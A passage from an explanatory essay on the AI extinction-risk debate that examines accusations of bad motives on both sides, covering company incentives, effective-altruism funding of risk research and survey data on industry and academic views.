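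### The charge of bad motives

Critics of the warnings say that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful and distract from the harm they already do. Some add that the companies want regulatory capture, or rules that suit them and smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Others blame the influence of effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Critics of the sceptics answer that companies make money by releasing AI quickly, and that nobody likes to think their life's work is dangerous.

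AAAI's panel doubted that a company benefits from a story in which its technology ends humanity. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and added that executives sound more sensible in the press than in private (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)). He is only one witness, but if he is right, the companies are playing down their fears. The idea that machines could take control is also older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect it, and Steve Omohundro published his paper on AI drives seven years before OpenAI existed.

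Donors do influence this research. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 debate and employed Joseph Carlsmith when he wrote his report, and the Cambridge safety fellowship funded Field's survey. Grace says that money for her survey has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. That is only partly reassuring, because funders' interests can affect which questions researchers ask, though they have much less influence over how 1,580 respondents answer.

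There is little sign that commercial interest explains scepticism among ordinary researchers. On a scale from 1 to 5, Field's industry respondents gave an average of 3.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and academics gave 3.27. Fewer than 20 respondents were from industry, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance. In Grace's survey, the median estimates of the chance of extinction or something similar were at least 5% in both groups. These surveys did not try to measure pride, which is harder to measure.

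Even good evidence of a motive wouldn't show who is right. Readers can check the gap that Guerzhoy found in van Rooij's proof regardless of who employs Guerzhoy, and Thorstad's opinion of effective altruism doesn't make his objections any better or worse. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim, as when a company assesses the safety of its own models or an employee gives a personal estimate of the chance of extinction. It is then reasonable to give the claim less weight, whether it is alarming or reassuring.
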